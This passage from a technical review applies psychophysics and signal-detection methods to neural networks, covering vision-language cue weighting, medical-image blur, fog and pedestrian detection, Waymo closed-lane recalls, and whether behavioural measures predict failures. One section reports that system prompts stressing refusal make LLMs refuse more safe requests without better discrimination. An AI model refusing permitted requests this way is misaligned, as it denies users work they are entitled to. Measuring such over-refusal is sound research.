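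Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's do. Many models gave a blurred image less weight in that task. GPT-5 Mini was the most accurate model in the maze task, but it gave the image too much weight when combining it with text. Its typical error, as a fraction of the error from always answering with the middle of the range, was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. Weighting each source by the inverse of its squared error would have given the image a weight of about 0.25%, yet the image still noticeably affected the combined answer.

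Ma and colleagues infer that capable models roughly weigh information by its reliability. The evidence from blurring supports this better than their overall score does. The score gives a point whenever the pull towards the middle increases or stays the same, so a model that ignored the manipulation could get the maximum score. One of the five manipulations was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer. A pull towards the middle is also weak evidence on its own, because a model that always hedged would show it too. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) found that vision-language models underestimate the number of items in an image when there are more than 50, which could reflect this pull or just poor counting.

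*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured the weights more directly, by making text and image disagree about a marker's position. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable. But without the ruler in the picture, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, compared with an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20. The models' use of reliability therefore depended on a readable scale in the image.

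### Evidence and harm as stimulus strength

Many judgements in text involve no number that an experimenter could vary. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a scale for one such judgement, whether an action is warranted. Their questions describe a state, such as a very dry room, and a tool, such as a humidifier. The strength of the evidence is how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the room, from −3 to +3, and the correct answer is "yes" when this number is above zero.

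In the 21 of 44 open models with the clearest results, the share of "yes" answers typically jumped between −1 and 0 on the computed evidence scale and was flat on either side. The models responded to whether an action would make things worse, but not to how much it would help or harm. This may be due more to the scale than to the models. A tool that helps by three steps isn't necessarily easier to recognise as helpful than one that helps by one, so the computed evidence may not measure difficulty.

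Most models also answered "yes" too rarely. To check whether this was real caution, the researchers asked the reverse question, whether using the tool was a mistake. Four of the 16 models tested this way had mostly been biased toward the word "no", while the other 12 remained cautious. A model's sensitivity agreed with its sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks, but its criterion didn't consistently carry over.

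The same distinction matters for refusals, because a model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them or just readier to refuse. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes.

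The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering to 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it fell in every model. Average d′ varied only between 2.25 and 2.46 across the types of prompt. With d′ at 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve d′.

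The direction of the shift is more reliable than the exact values. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample. Answering a dangerous request with a clarifying question also counted as a miss. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

A full psychometric function for refusals would need requests graded by harm. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses five levels, but takes the most harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. A jump in refusals at that level could therefore be due to the prompts' familiar wording as well as their greater harm.

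## Controlled tests on medical images and road scenes

Neural networks now read medical scans and steer cars, and their errors can injure people. An experimenter can gradually vary the sharpness, contrast and distance of objects in these images, so the methods used to measure thresholds for photographs and face recognition also work here.

### Blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared radiologists with networks on blurred mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Ten radiologists judged whether each breast in 720 screening exams contained a cancer. There were nine levels of blur, including none. The other eight weakened detail smaller than a set size, which ranged from 0.17 mm to 4 mm on the breast. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level, because remembering an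 exam could have affected a second answer. The networks judged every exam at every level.

To fill the gaps in the radiologists' data, the researchers fitted the same statistical model to both groups:

P("cancer") = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term b stands for the type of lesion, μ for the individual case, ν for the reader's habits and γ for the effect of the blur. If b, μ and ν add up to 0.85, the reader says "cancer" 70% of the time without blur. A blur with γ = −1 lowers this to 46%.

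A negative γ could result from a shift in criterion alone, so Makino and colleagues also measured how well the answers separated cancers from other cases. For yes/no answers, their measure equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

Blur made both the networks and the radiologists worse at finding microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks less confident and less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. This difference between networks and radiologists disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion. At a hospital with a slightly blurry machine, a network could therefore miss soft-tissue cancers while the radiologists see nothing wrong with the images.

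The evidence that radiologists were unaffected is weak, because the exams contained only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. With ten radiologists and nine levels, there were about 33 answers per level. If the radiologists were right 70% of the time, the standard error would be eight percentage points even if the answers were independent, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in accuracy.

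The researchers then trained new networks on blurred images. These networks separated soft-tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images, but blur still made microcalcifications harder to detect. Detecting soft-tissue lesions therefore doesn't require fine detail, and the original networks probably failed mainly because the blurred images were unlike their training images.

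To locate this detail, Makino and colleagues had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions affected the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. The researchers conclude that much of the detail the networks use lies where radiologists see little of interest. But the area outside the marked regions is usually much larger than the area inside, so blurring it also makes more of the image unfamiliar to the networks. Blurring equal areas inside and outside the regions would be a fairer comparison.

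### A sign of disease or a mark of the machine

Fine detail outside the suspicious regions could be a real sign of disease. Some cancers pull on the surrounding tissue and produce thin, radiating lines, and a network might detect fainter changes like these than a radiologist does. But the detail could also come from the X-ray machine, since machines differ in noise and sharpness, and some are used to examine more women with cancer than others. Makino and colleagues cite a pneumonia network that exploited differences in pneumonia rates between sites.

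Suppose machine A is in a hospital where 100 of 1,000 women have cancer, and machine B is in a screening van where 10 of 1,000 do. A network that recognises only the machine, and flags every image from A and none from B, finds 100 of the 110 cancers (91%) and wrongly flags 900 of the 1,890 women without cancer (48%). It can't separate women with cancer from the others on either machine, because it gives every image from the same machine the same answer, but the combined results make it seem to have learned something about cancer.

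The first test is therefore to measure performance separately for each machine. A cue that only identifies the machine should no longer help, while a real sign still should. This test won't catch artefacts that vary between images from the same machine, such as a setting that staff change for women with a lump.

A stricter test would swap the fine detail between cancer-free images from the two machines. If a network's score rises whenever an image receives detail from machine A, the network is responding to the machine. Swapping detail between two images from the same machine would show how much of the change comes from the editing. This control matters because the blur may have disrupted the networks without removing any cue for cancer.

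In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. They used both a single cut-off score for all devices and a separate one for each. Separate cut-offs can correct for a device that raises or lowers every score, but not for one that makes cancers harder to distinguish. The study included only 130 cancers, and each device was used on different women, so it can't isolate the effect of the device as a controlled test could.

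A system can also reach a correct answer by using the wrong part of the image. If mammograms are scored only by breast, a system that flags the breast with cancer because of a harmless spot gets full credit. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) therefore scored a commercial system and 1,258 human readers by lesion location as well as by breast.

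Simulated lesions give the experimenter even more control, because the same lesion can be inserted into images from any machine. *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* used them to measure the contrast thresholds of six radiologists. The researchers inserted clusters of microcalcifications into real mammograms and had the radiologists choose among four alternatives. A staircase lowered the contrast after three correct answers and raised it after one mistake. The staircase settles at the contrast where the chance of three correct answers in a row is one half (p³ = 0.5), so each answer has about a 79% chance of being correct. The study tested only people, but researchers could use the same images to measure a network's threshold on each machine.

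In computed tomography (CT), a neural network may stand in for a radiologist as the observer that helps choose scanner settings. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested such a network on faint objects in a phantom, a test object used in place of a patient. Adversarial perturbations too small to see caused misclassification rates of up to 75%. This is little evidence about how the network handles ordinary scanner noise, but it shows that the network's sensitivity can differ greatly from a radiologist's, so a scanner setting chosen with the network could be wrong for a radiologist.

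Other recent tests cover more kinds of scan. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 12 general distortions, such as noise and blur, and artefacts specific to each type of scanner, such as the streaks metal implants cause in CT. It sets their strength by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how much an altered image resembles the original. Equal similarity doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, because blurring away a few white specks barely changes a mammogram but can remove the only sign of a cancer. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) measures cue profiles for infrared and stained-tissue images, using seven frequency bands and removing shape, texture and colour in steps.

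*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tests whether models can tell two kinds of brain tumour apart. The correct answers come from tissue samples, so a model can't score well just by copying radiologists' mistakes. Two neuroradiologists also marked which slices of each scan contain the tumour, so the experimenters can separate those slices from the rest.

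### Fog, darkness and distance

For a pedestrian detector, the most useful threshold is often a distance, because a car needs room to stop. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sets this distance at 22 m for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. The car covers 3.3 m during 0.4 seconds of processing and 11.8 m while braking. A 2 m margin and the 4 m from the car's rear axle to its front bring the total to about 21 m, slightly below the paper's figure. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives 44 m.

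*AdvSerial* (2026) measured detection range for roadside cameras. A person walked from 5 m to 30 m away in good and poor light, and a detection counted as failed if the label was wrong, the confidence was 0.5 or lower, or the predicted box overlapped too little with the person. Poor light shortened the detectors' stable range by 2 to 5 m. For a detector on a car travelling at 30 km/h, a drop in range from 25 m to 21 m would matter. A test that stops at 30 m can't show whether a detector's range is long enough for a car at 50 km/h.

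Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate it with a standard formula:

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness without fog and A the brightness of the fog itself. The fraction t is how much of the object's contrast survives at distance d, and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%. The formula gives these values for the three fog densities in *FogDrive*:

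| Visibility | Contrast left at 22 m | Contrast left at 44 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 165 m | 67% | 45% |
| 100 m | 52% | 27% |
| 50 m | 27% | 7% |

A contrast threshold can therefore predict a detection range. If a detector needs 30% of the clear-air contrast, it should miss pedestrians beyond about 40 m when visibility is 100 m, and beyond 20 m when visibility is 50 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h can't stop within 20 m. The prediction covers only the camera, and a car with radar may do better. Panwar and colleagues found that radar improved vehicle detection at every fog density, but they did not include pedestrians.

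They also found that SSIM poorly predicted whether removing fog from an image would help a detector, which is another reason to doubt that distortions matched by SSIM are equally harmful.

Three fog densities may be too few to find where detection drops sharply. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone-detection network at more finely spaced densities. The network's detection score fell from 0.492 without fog to 0.114 in the densest fog, with the steepest losses in light to moderate fog. A straight line between the scores at the two extremes would therefore overestimate performance in between.

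The boxes that the drone detector still drew in dense fog were about as accurate as those it drew in clear air. It missed drones mostly because its confidence fell below the cut-off for reporting one. A lower cut-off might recover some of the missed drones but also produce more false alarms.

It is harder to isolate one property in ordinary recordings. On KITTI, a set of recorded road scenes, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. But the largely hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 m compared with 13.2 m), so distance may account for some of the extra misses. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could cover the same pedestrian by 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at a fixed distance.

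All these results come from recorded, staged or simulated scenes, and none of the studies links a detector's threshold to its failures in traffic. Unpublished company data may contain such a link, but a tester can't use these results to convert a threshold into an expected number of accidents.

### Which failures would a tester have looked for?

In November 2026, California barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November.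 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them.

The published accounts of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes don't establish that the cars failed to see cones or signs. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions only unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and says Waymo was still working on a remedy.

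*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of similar incidents in April and May. In Phoenix, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the problem to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

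A controlled test could separate these causes by varying the spacing of the cones with and without another hazard, such as a car braking ahead. A car that fails to recognise the closure should enter the closed lane more often as the gaps widen, even on an empty road. A car that recognises the closure but gives it too little priority should stay out on an empty road and enter when the other hazard appears. The response is whether the car enters the lane, and the observer is the whole car, because testing the detector alone would miss a fault in priorities.

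Several other Waymo failures involved more than detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Claims Journal reports a collision after a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view.

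| Failure | What a tester could vary | Would a graded test of the detector on still images cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing ramp closure signs | Distance, size and contrast of the sign | Yes |
| Driving between cones | Cone spacing and the presence of another hazard | Only the effect of spacing on recognition |
| Collision after an officer was hidden | How long the officer stays hidden | No |
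| Not stopping for a flooded lane | Water depth and the car's speed | No |
| Leaving a school bus too early | How long the stop arm stays out | No |
| Entering closed lanes in November | Depends on the cause, which the accounts don't give | Unknown |

Even for signs, a threshold is a poor guide to rare failures, because it marks the point where a detector fails often, and a detector in a car should almost never fail. If a detector makes no errors on 500 test images, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 60 missed signs in 10,000.

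The Waymo incidents don't give the missing rate either, because the published counts leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. To compare a laboratory curve with road performance, Waymo would need to log every closure its cars encounter, including the lighting, the cone spacing, the distance at which the signs became visible, and whether the car stayed out.

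## Studies that test whether the measurements predict failures

Researchers who lack records from real-world use, such as driving or medicine, can still compare behavioural measurements of networks with the same networks' performance under a separate distribution shift. The measurements could predict performance at untested levels of the measured property, how networks rank on a different shift, or a particular failure, including the wrong answer the network gives. Most of these studies test predictions of rankings, and none predicts a particular wrong answer.

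### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested ranking predictions on the 48 ResNet-50s whose noise channels they had measured. All the networks learned from ImageNet alone, but their training methods differed. Some trained on altered or stylised photographs, for example, and others on adversarial attacks.

The researchers took six measurements of each network and compared them with its accuracy on ordinary photographs, on corrupted or unusually hard photographs, on images in other styles (such as cartoons and sketches), and under adversarial attack.

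| Measurement | Method | Main relation to performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape bias | Style-transfer images with conflicting cues | Higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs |
| Low-frequency bias | Accuracy with only coarse detail left, divided by normal accuracy | Related to adversarial robustness, but to little else |
| High-frequency bias | The same, with only fine detail left | Higher bias went with better performance on everything except attacks |
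| Channel width | Critical band masking | Related to corruption robustness in one direction and to adversarial robustness in the other |
| Channel centre | Critical band masking | None |
| Peak noise sensitivity | Critical band masking | Weak, since many networks had nearly the same value |

No measurement predicted performance in all four kinds of test. Some results also contradict the idea that human-like networks generalise better. People have a strong shape bias, but networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks that could recognise images from fine detail alone did better on most tests, although people can recognise little that way. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that this ability may itself be a shortcut. Even the best network recognised only 9% of images from fine detail alone.

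Ranking networks by a measurement also fails to predict performance when the relationship between the two changes direction. In one series of networks, each trained against stronger attacks than the last, ordinary accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1%, while accuracy under attack rose from 18.9% to 64.4% and then fell to 53.6%. The adversarially trained networks with a shape bias of about 50% performed best under attacks and changes of style, so neither more nor less shape bias was reliably better.

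Holding the architecture fixed matters because architecture can affect both the measurement and the outcome. Suppose three CNNs have shape biases of 20%, 30% and 40% and score 41%, 40% and 41% on sketches, while three vision transformers have shape biases of 60%, 70% and 80% and score 61%, 60% and 61%. Across all six networks, the correlation between shape bias and sketch accuracy is 0.92. Within each group of three it is zero, so there is no reason to think that raising a CNN's shape bias would improve its sketch accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once they fixed the architecture.

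Training methods can mislead in the same way. The adversarially trained networks had some of the narrowest channels and produced part of the trend for channel width. They were also very similar, differing only in the attack they had trained on.

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was competitive with all six measurements as a predictor. Its average correlation with accuracy on the other tests was 0.79, excluding stylised photographs and adversarial attacks. A developer choosing among these networks could therefore learn a lot from their ImageNet accuracy, which is already available.

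This doesn't make the biases useless, because a measurement can have no correlation with performance under a shift and still improve a prediction based on accuracy. The partial correlation shows whether it does:

r(m, s | a) = [r(m, s) − r(m, a) r(s, a)] / √([1 − r(m, a)²][1 − r(s, a)²])

Here m is the measurement, s the performance under the shift and a the ordinary accuracy. Suppose shape bias has a correlation of −0.5 with ordinary accuracy and 0 with sketch accuracy, and the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.79. The partial correlation is then 0.395 / 0.531 = 0.74. Among networks that do equally well on ordinary photographs, those with more shape bias would strongly tend to classify sketches more accurately. Gavrikov and Keuper tested each bias alone and left open whether a combination would predict performance better. They published their measurements, so anyone could calculate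 the partial correlations.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, report a more favourable result for some measurements. They compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to biological vision, and on resistance to adversarial attacks. Average similarity was only weakly related to resistance, but benchmarks of selectivity for texture or shape predicted it strongly. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would seldom produce a correlation much above 0.3 with this many models and benchmarks. But the models differed in both architecture and training, which may explain the relationship. The texture and shape benchmarks could still help someone choose from a similar collection of models.

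### Distance from the training data

In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested whether measurements at some levels of a property predict performance at other levels. Each CNN was given a bar chart with two marked bars and estimated the shorter bar's height as a fraction of the taller one's. The researchers knew which values each network had trained on.

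The possible ratios ran from 0.06 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. In each run, the researchers reserved 19 ratios for testing and 19 for tuning. They then chose 28 of the other 56 for training in one of four ways:

- at random
- spread as evenly as possible over the range
- as far as possible from the test ratios
- from the low end of the range only

All the networks in a run took the same test, whichever ratios they had trained on. The researchers also reduced the number of training ratios to 14, 7 and 3, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 80 runs. They repeated this with bar heights instead of ratios.

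For each run, they calculated the average distance from a test value to the nearest training value. For example, if a network is trained on ratios of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 and tested on 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the distances are 0.05, 0 and 0.40, which average 0.15. The correlation between this average distance and the network's average error was 0.98 for ratios and 0.94 for heights.

Networks trained only on low ratios were accurate within that range, with an average error of 0.008. Above it, their error grew almost linearly. In this case, the edge of the training data showed where errors would start to grow, although extrapolating a performance curve is usually risky.

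The correlations are less surprising than they look, because when answers are numbers and the shift runs along a single scale, even a crude rule makes error correlate closely with training-test distance. For example, a network that always answered with the nearest ratio from its training data would have an average error exactly equal to that distance, though the CNNs may not follow this rule.

One of the researchers' registered hypotheses was that training ratios far from the test ratios would increase errors, but with 28 training ratios the increase was not significant. They adopted the distance measure afterwards to explain why a few evenly spread training values worked so well. Its correlation with error was also 0.97 in two new tasks, counting cells in simulated microscope images and counting nodes in diagrams, which is better evidence for the measure than a good fit to the original data.

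Human difficulty would have predicted these errors poorly, because the correlation between human and CNN errors on ratios was only 0.01. People's average error was 0.056, compared with 0.013 for CNNs trained on all 56 available ratios.

For a model trained on web data, the distance is much harder to calculate. There can be billions of training images, and the developer may not publish them. Photographs also differ in many ways, including lighting, pose and background, so there is no single scale like the ratio of two bars. The LAION-C researchers had to rely on image searches and on distances in a network's features.

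The choice of distance measure also matters, since networks trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise, even though people see the two as similar. Measuring distance in the network's own features doesn't fully solve this, because a network that ignores a difference between two images will place them close together even if that difference changes the right answer.

### Training networks to agree with people

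Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed networks to make them more human-like and then measured their robustness. They used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. The training had three stages:

1. The researchers adjusted the features of a large image-and-text model, the "teacher", to match human choices. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits the score to about 67%.
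2. The teacher judged ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs.
3. Other networks learned to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The retrained networks did better on BREEDS, a set of tests whose training and test images show different kinds of the same thing, such as Dalmatians in training and poodles in the test. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

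This is evidence that an intervention can improve performance on a different shift, but the human judgements may not explain all of the improvement. In the longer version that Muttenthaler and colleagues first posted in 2024, they repeated the training with a teacher that had not learned from people. Most of the benefit remained for classification from a single example per category, and the human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement. That control doesn't show how much the human judgements contributed on BREEDS or ImageNet-A.

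The benefit also varies by network and type of shift. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.8 points on average but fell slightly for networks from the SigLIP family. For the newer SigLIP2, the effect on out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful.

Results in the longer version are also mixed on whether the networks that agree best with people perform best on other tests. Among three sizes of the same vision transformer, the smallest led on both agreement and BREEDS before the extra training, and the largest led on both afterwards. With only three networks, though, such a match could easily be luck. Two networks of the same size had similar agreement but very different scores. After the extra training, the ImageNet transformer and a SigLIP model agreed with people on 60% and 63% of the odd-one-out choices, but scored 15% and 37% on ImageNet-A, and 40% and 81% on cartoons,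 sculptures and other renditions. Their original training evidently mattered much more than the small difference in agreement.

Other researchers have trained networks to imitate the brain instead of human judgements. *Monkey upload* does this with recordings from several stages of the macaque visual system. According to the paper, earlier work mostly focused on the first cortical stage and mainly reported better resistance to attacks and corruptions. But training networks towards the human frequency channel made them easier to fool, so the benefit must depend on which human property a developer copies.

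### Robust or accurate without being human-like

A network can also become robust without learning human categories. Reznik and colleagues computed 1,008 images that each made two of four adversarially trained networks disagree, and 60 people chose between the two networks' answers, such as "lion" and "race car". This tests a ranking prediction in reverse, using robustness to predict agreement with people.

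On the images designed to target it, each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. Individual scores could still have differed, but no network did much better than the others. A network that shared human category boundaries would have scored about 86%.

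Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to design the images, provide a fairer estimate. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants significantly more often. All 17 were near the top of a robustness leaderboard, so a wider range of networks might still show a relationship.

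High accuracy doesn't guarantee similarity to people either. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex. Networks predicted the neurons' responses better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was among the most accurate, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

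Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared the image regions that people marked as useful for recognition with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people most closely, though adversarial training may make these pixel maps less noisy, which would explain part of its lead. The decline in neural similarity is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared when the researchers ranked the networks by accuracy on more difficult versions of ImageNet. Networks can therefore improve on hard images while becoming worse models of primate vision, so a low similarity score does not by itself predict poor performance.

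### From a measured heuristic to a predicted failure

Predicting a particular failure takes a longer argument than predicting a ranking. Imagine that tests show a skin-lesion network calling lesions malignant when they are redder than some threshold. A clinic then buys a camera that makes every image slightly redder. The prediction is that the network will start to call harmless moles malignant. It depends on five premises:

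1. On the test images, the network's answers follow redness.
2. They also follow redness on the clinic's ordinary images.
3. The new camera adds enough redness to push some harmless moles past the threshold.
4. No other cue, and no later check, corrects the answer.
5. Such moles are common enough at the clinic for the errors to matter.

One objection to the first premise is that another rule could produce the same curve. The network might use the contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, which also changes when an experimenter reddens the lesion. The experimenter can still predict failures without knowing which rule the network uses, as long as the redness and contrast rules give the same answers over the range of changes the camera causes. Otherwise, the experimenter should test the network on images for which the two rules give different answers.

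A rule that correctly describes a network's behaviour on the test images may not hold in the clinic. ResNet-50's shape bias, for example, was much higher on rendered objects than on style-transfer images. The best way to check is to measure the curve on the clinic's own photographs, with small changes of colour. Digital reddening may still differ from the reddening a camera produces.

The third premise raises a more practical difficulty, because to find out how much redness the new camera adds, the clinic would have to photograph the same lesions with both the old and new cameras. It could then run the network on both sets of photographs and count the errors without using the curve, which is a better test for a single camera. The curve is useful when cameras change often, because the clinic can estimate the next camera's effect from a few colour measurements, as long as the cameras differ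 mainly in colour.

The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Networks combine cues, so a regular border might outweigh the extra redness. An experimenter can vary redness and border shape together, but the number of combinations grows quickly as cues are added. Five levels of two cues make 25 combinations, and five levels of six cues make 15,625. Testing them all soon becomes impractical, so the experimenter has to choose combinations based on the changes the clinic expects. If the premise is wrong, the error tends to be on the safe side, because another cue may prevent the predicted failure. The exception is when a second cue changes with the first and makes the failure worse.

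As for the fifth premise, a threshold doesn't measure how many moles lie close to it, but the clinic can count them from its records. If 8% of the moles that doctors found harmless lie just below the threshold, close enough for the camera to shift them past it, the clinic should expect about eight more false alarms per 100 harmless moles.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only 59% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁵ = 0.59). A ranking prediction avoids most of these premises because it needs only a stable relationship between a measurement and performance. It does assume that the next network resembles those in the sample, which may be false if that network was trained with a new method.

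### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would test all three kinds of prediction on the same networks. One team would make the measurements, and another would choose the distribution shifts and keep them secret. The study could run as follows:

1. The first team trains networks with several architectures and training methods, and starts each combination from several random states. Comparisons within an architecture then show whether a relationship depends on differences between designs.
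2. It measures each network's ordinary accuracy, cue use, noise thresholds and frequency channel. It also decides how to read out the answers, so that nobody can later pick the readout that fits best.
3. It registers its predictions publicly, including the formula that turns the measurements into a ranking.
4. The second team releases the shifted images, such as photographs from a new camera, scans from another hospital and distortions unlike any in the training data. It runs all the networks with the same image processing, because Gavrikov and Keuper found that differences in processing had made some published results impossible to compare.

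The predictions need different baselines. For untested levels of a property, the psychometric function should predict performance more accurately than a straight line between the two nearest measurements. For rankings, a formula that includes the psychophysical measurements should have a lower prediction error than one that uses ordinary accuracy alone, when both are tested on networks that the team did not use to fit them. A tougher baseline would use both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on one standard set of corruptions. In Gavrikov and Keuper's data, accuracy on a set of ten corruptions had an average correlation of 0.83 with the other tests, slightly higher than that of ordinary accuracy.

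To test predictions of particular failures, the team would register beforehand which images each network will get wrong and what it will answer. Vo and colleagues did something similar when they predicted that models would count four legs on a five-legged dog. The baseline should predict errors from each network's usual confusions, because a network that often mistakes huskies for wolves will probably do so in fog too. A measured heuristic has to predict errors that this baseline misses.

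A study needs about 86 independent networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. With 48, it can reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.4 or more. Networks that differ only in their random starting state are not fully independent, so a study that uses them would need more. Public collections contain hundreds of trained networks and would greatly reduce the computing required, but architecture, training data and training method vary together across those networks. A reasonable compromise would be to fit the formula on public networks and test it on a smaller set trained for the purpose.

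The measurements would be useful for safety testing if they predicted particular wrong answers, even if combining them with ordinary accuracy did not improve the rankings of networks. A developer would choose a network by its accuracy and use the measured heuristics to decide which inputs to test before release.
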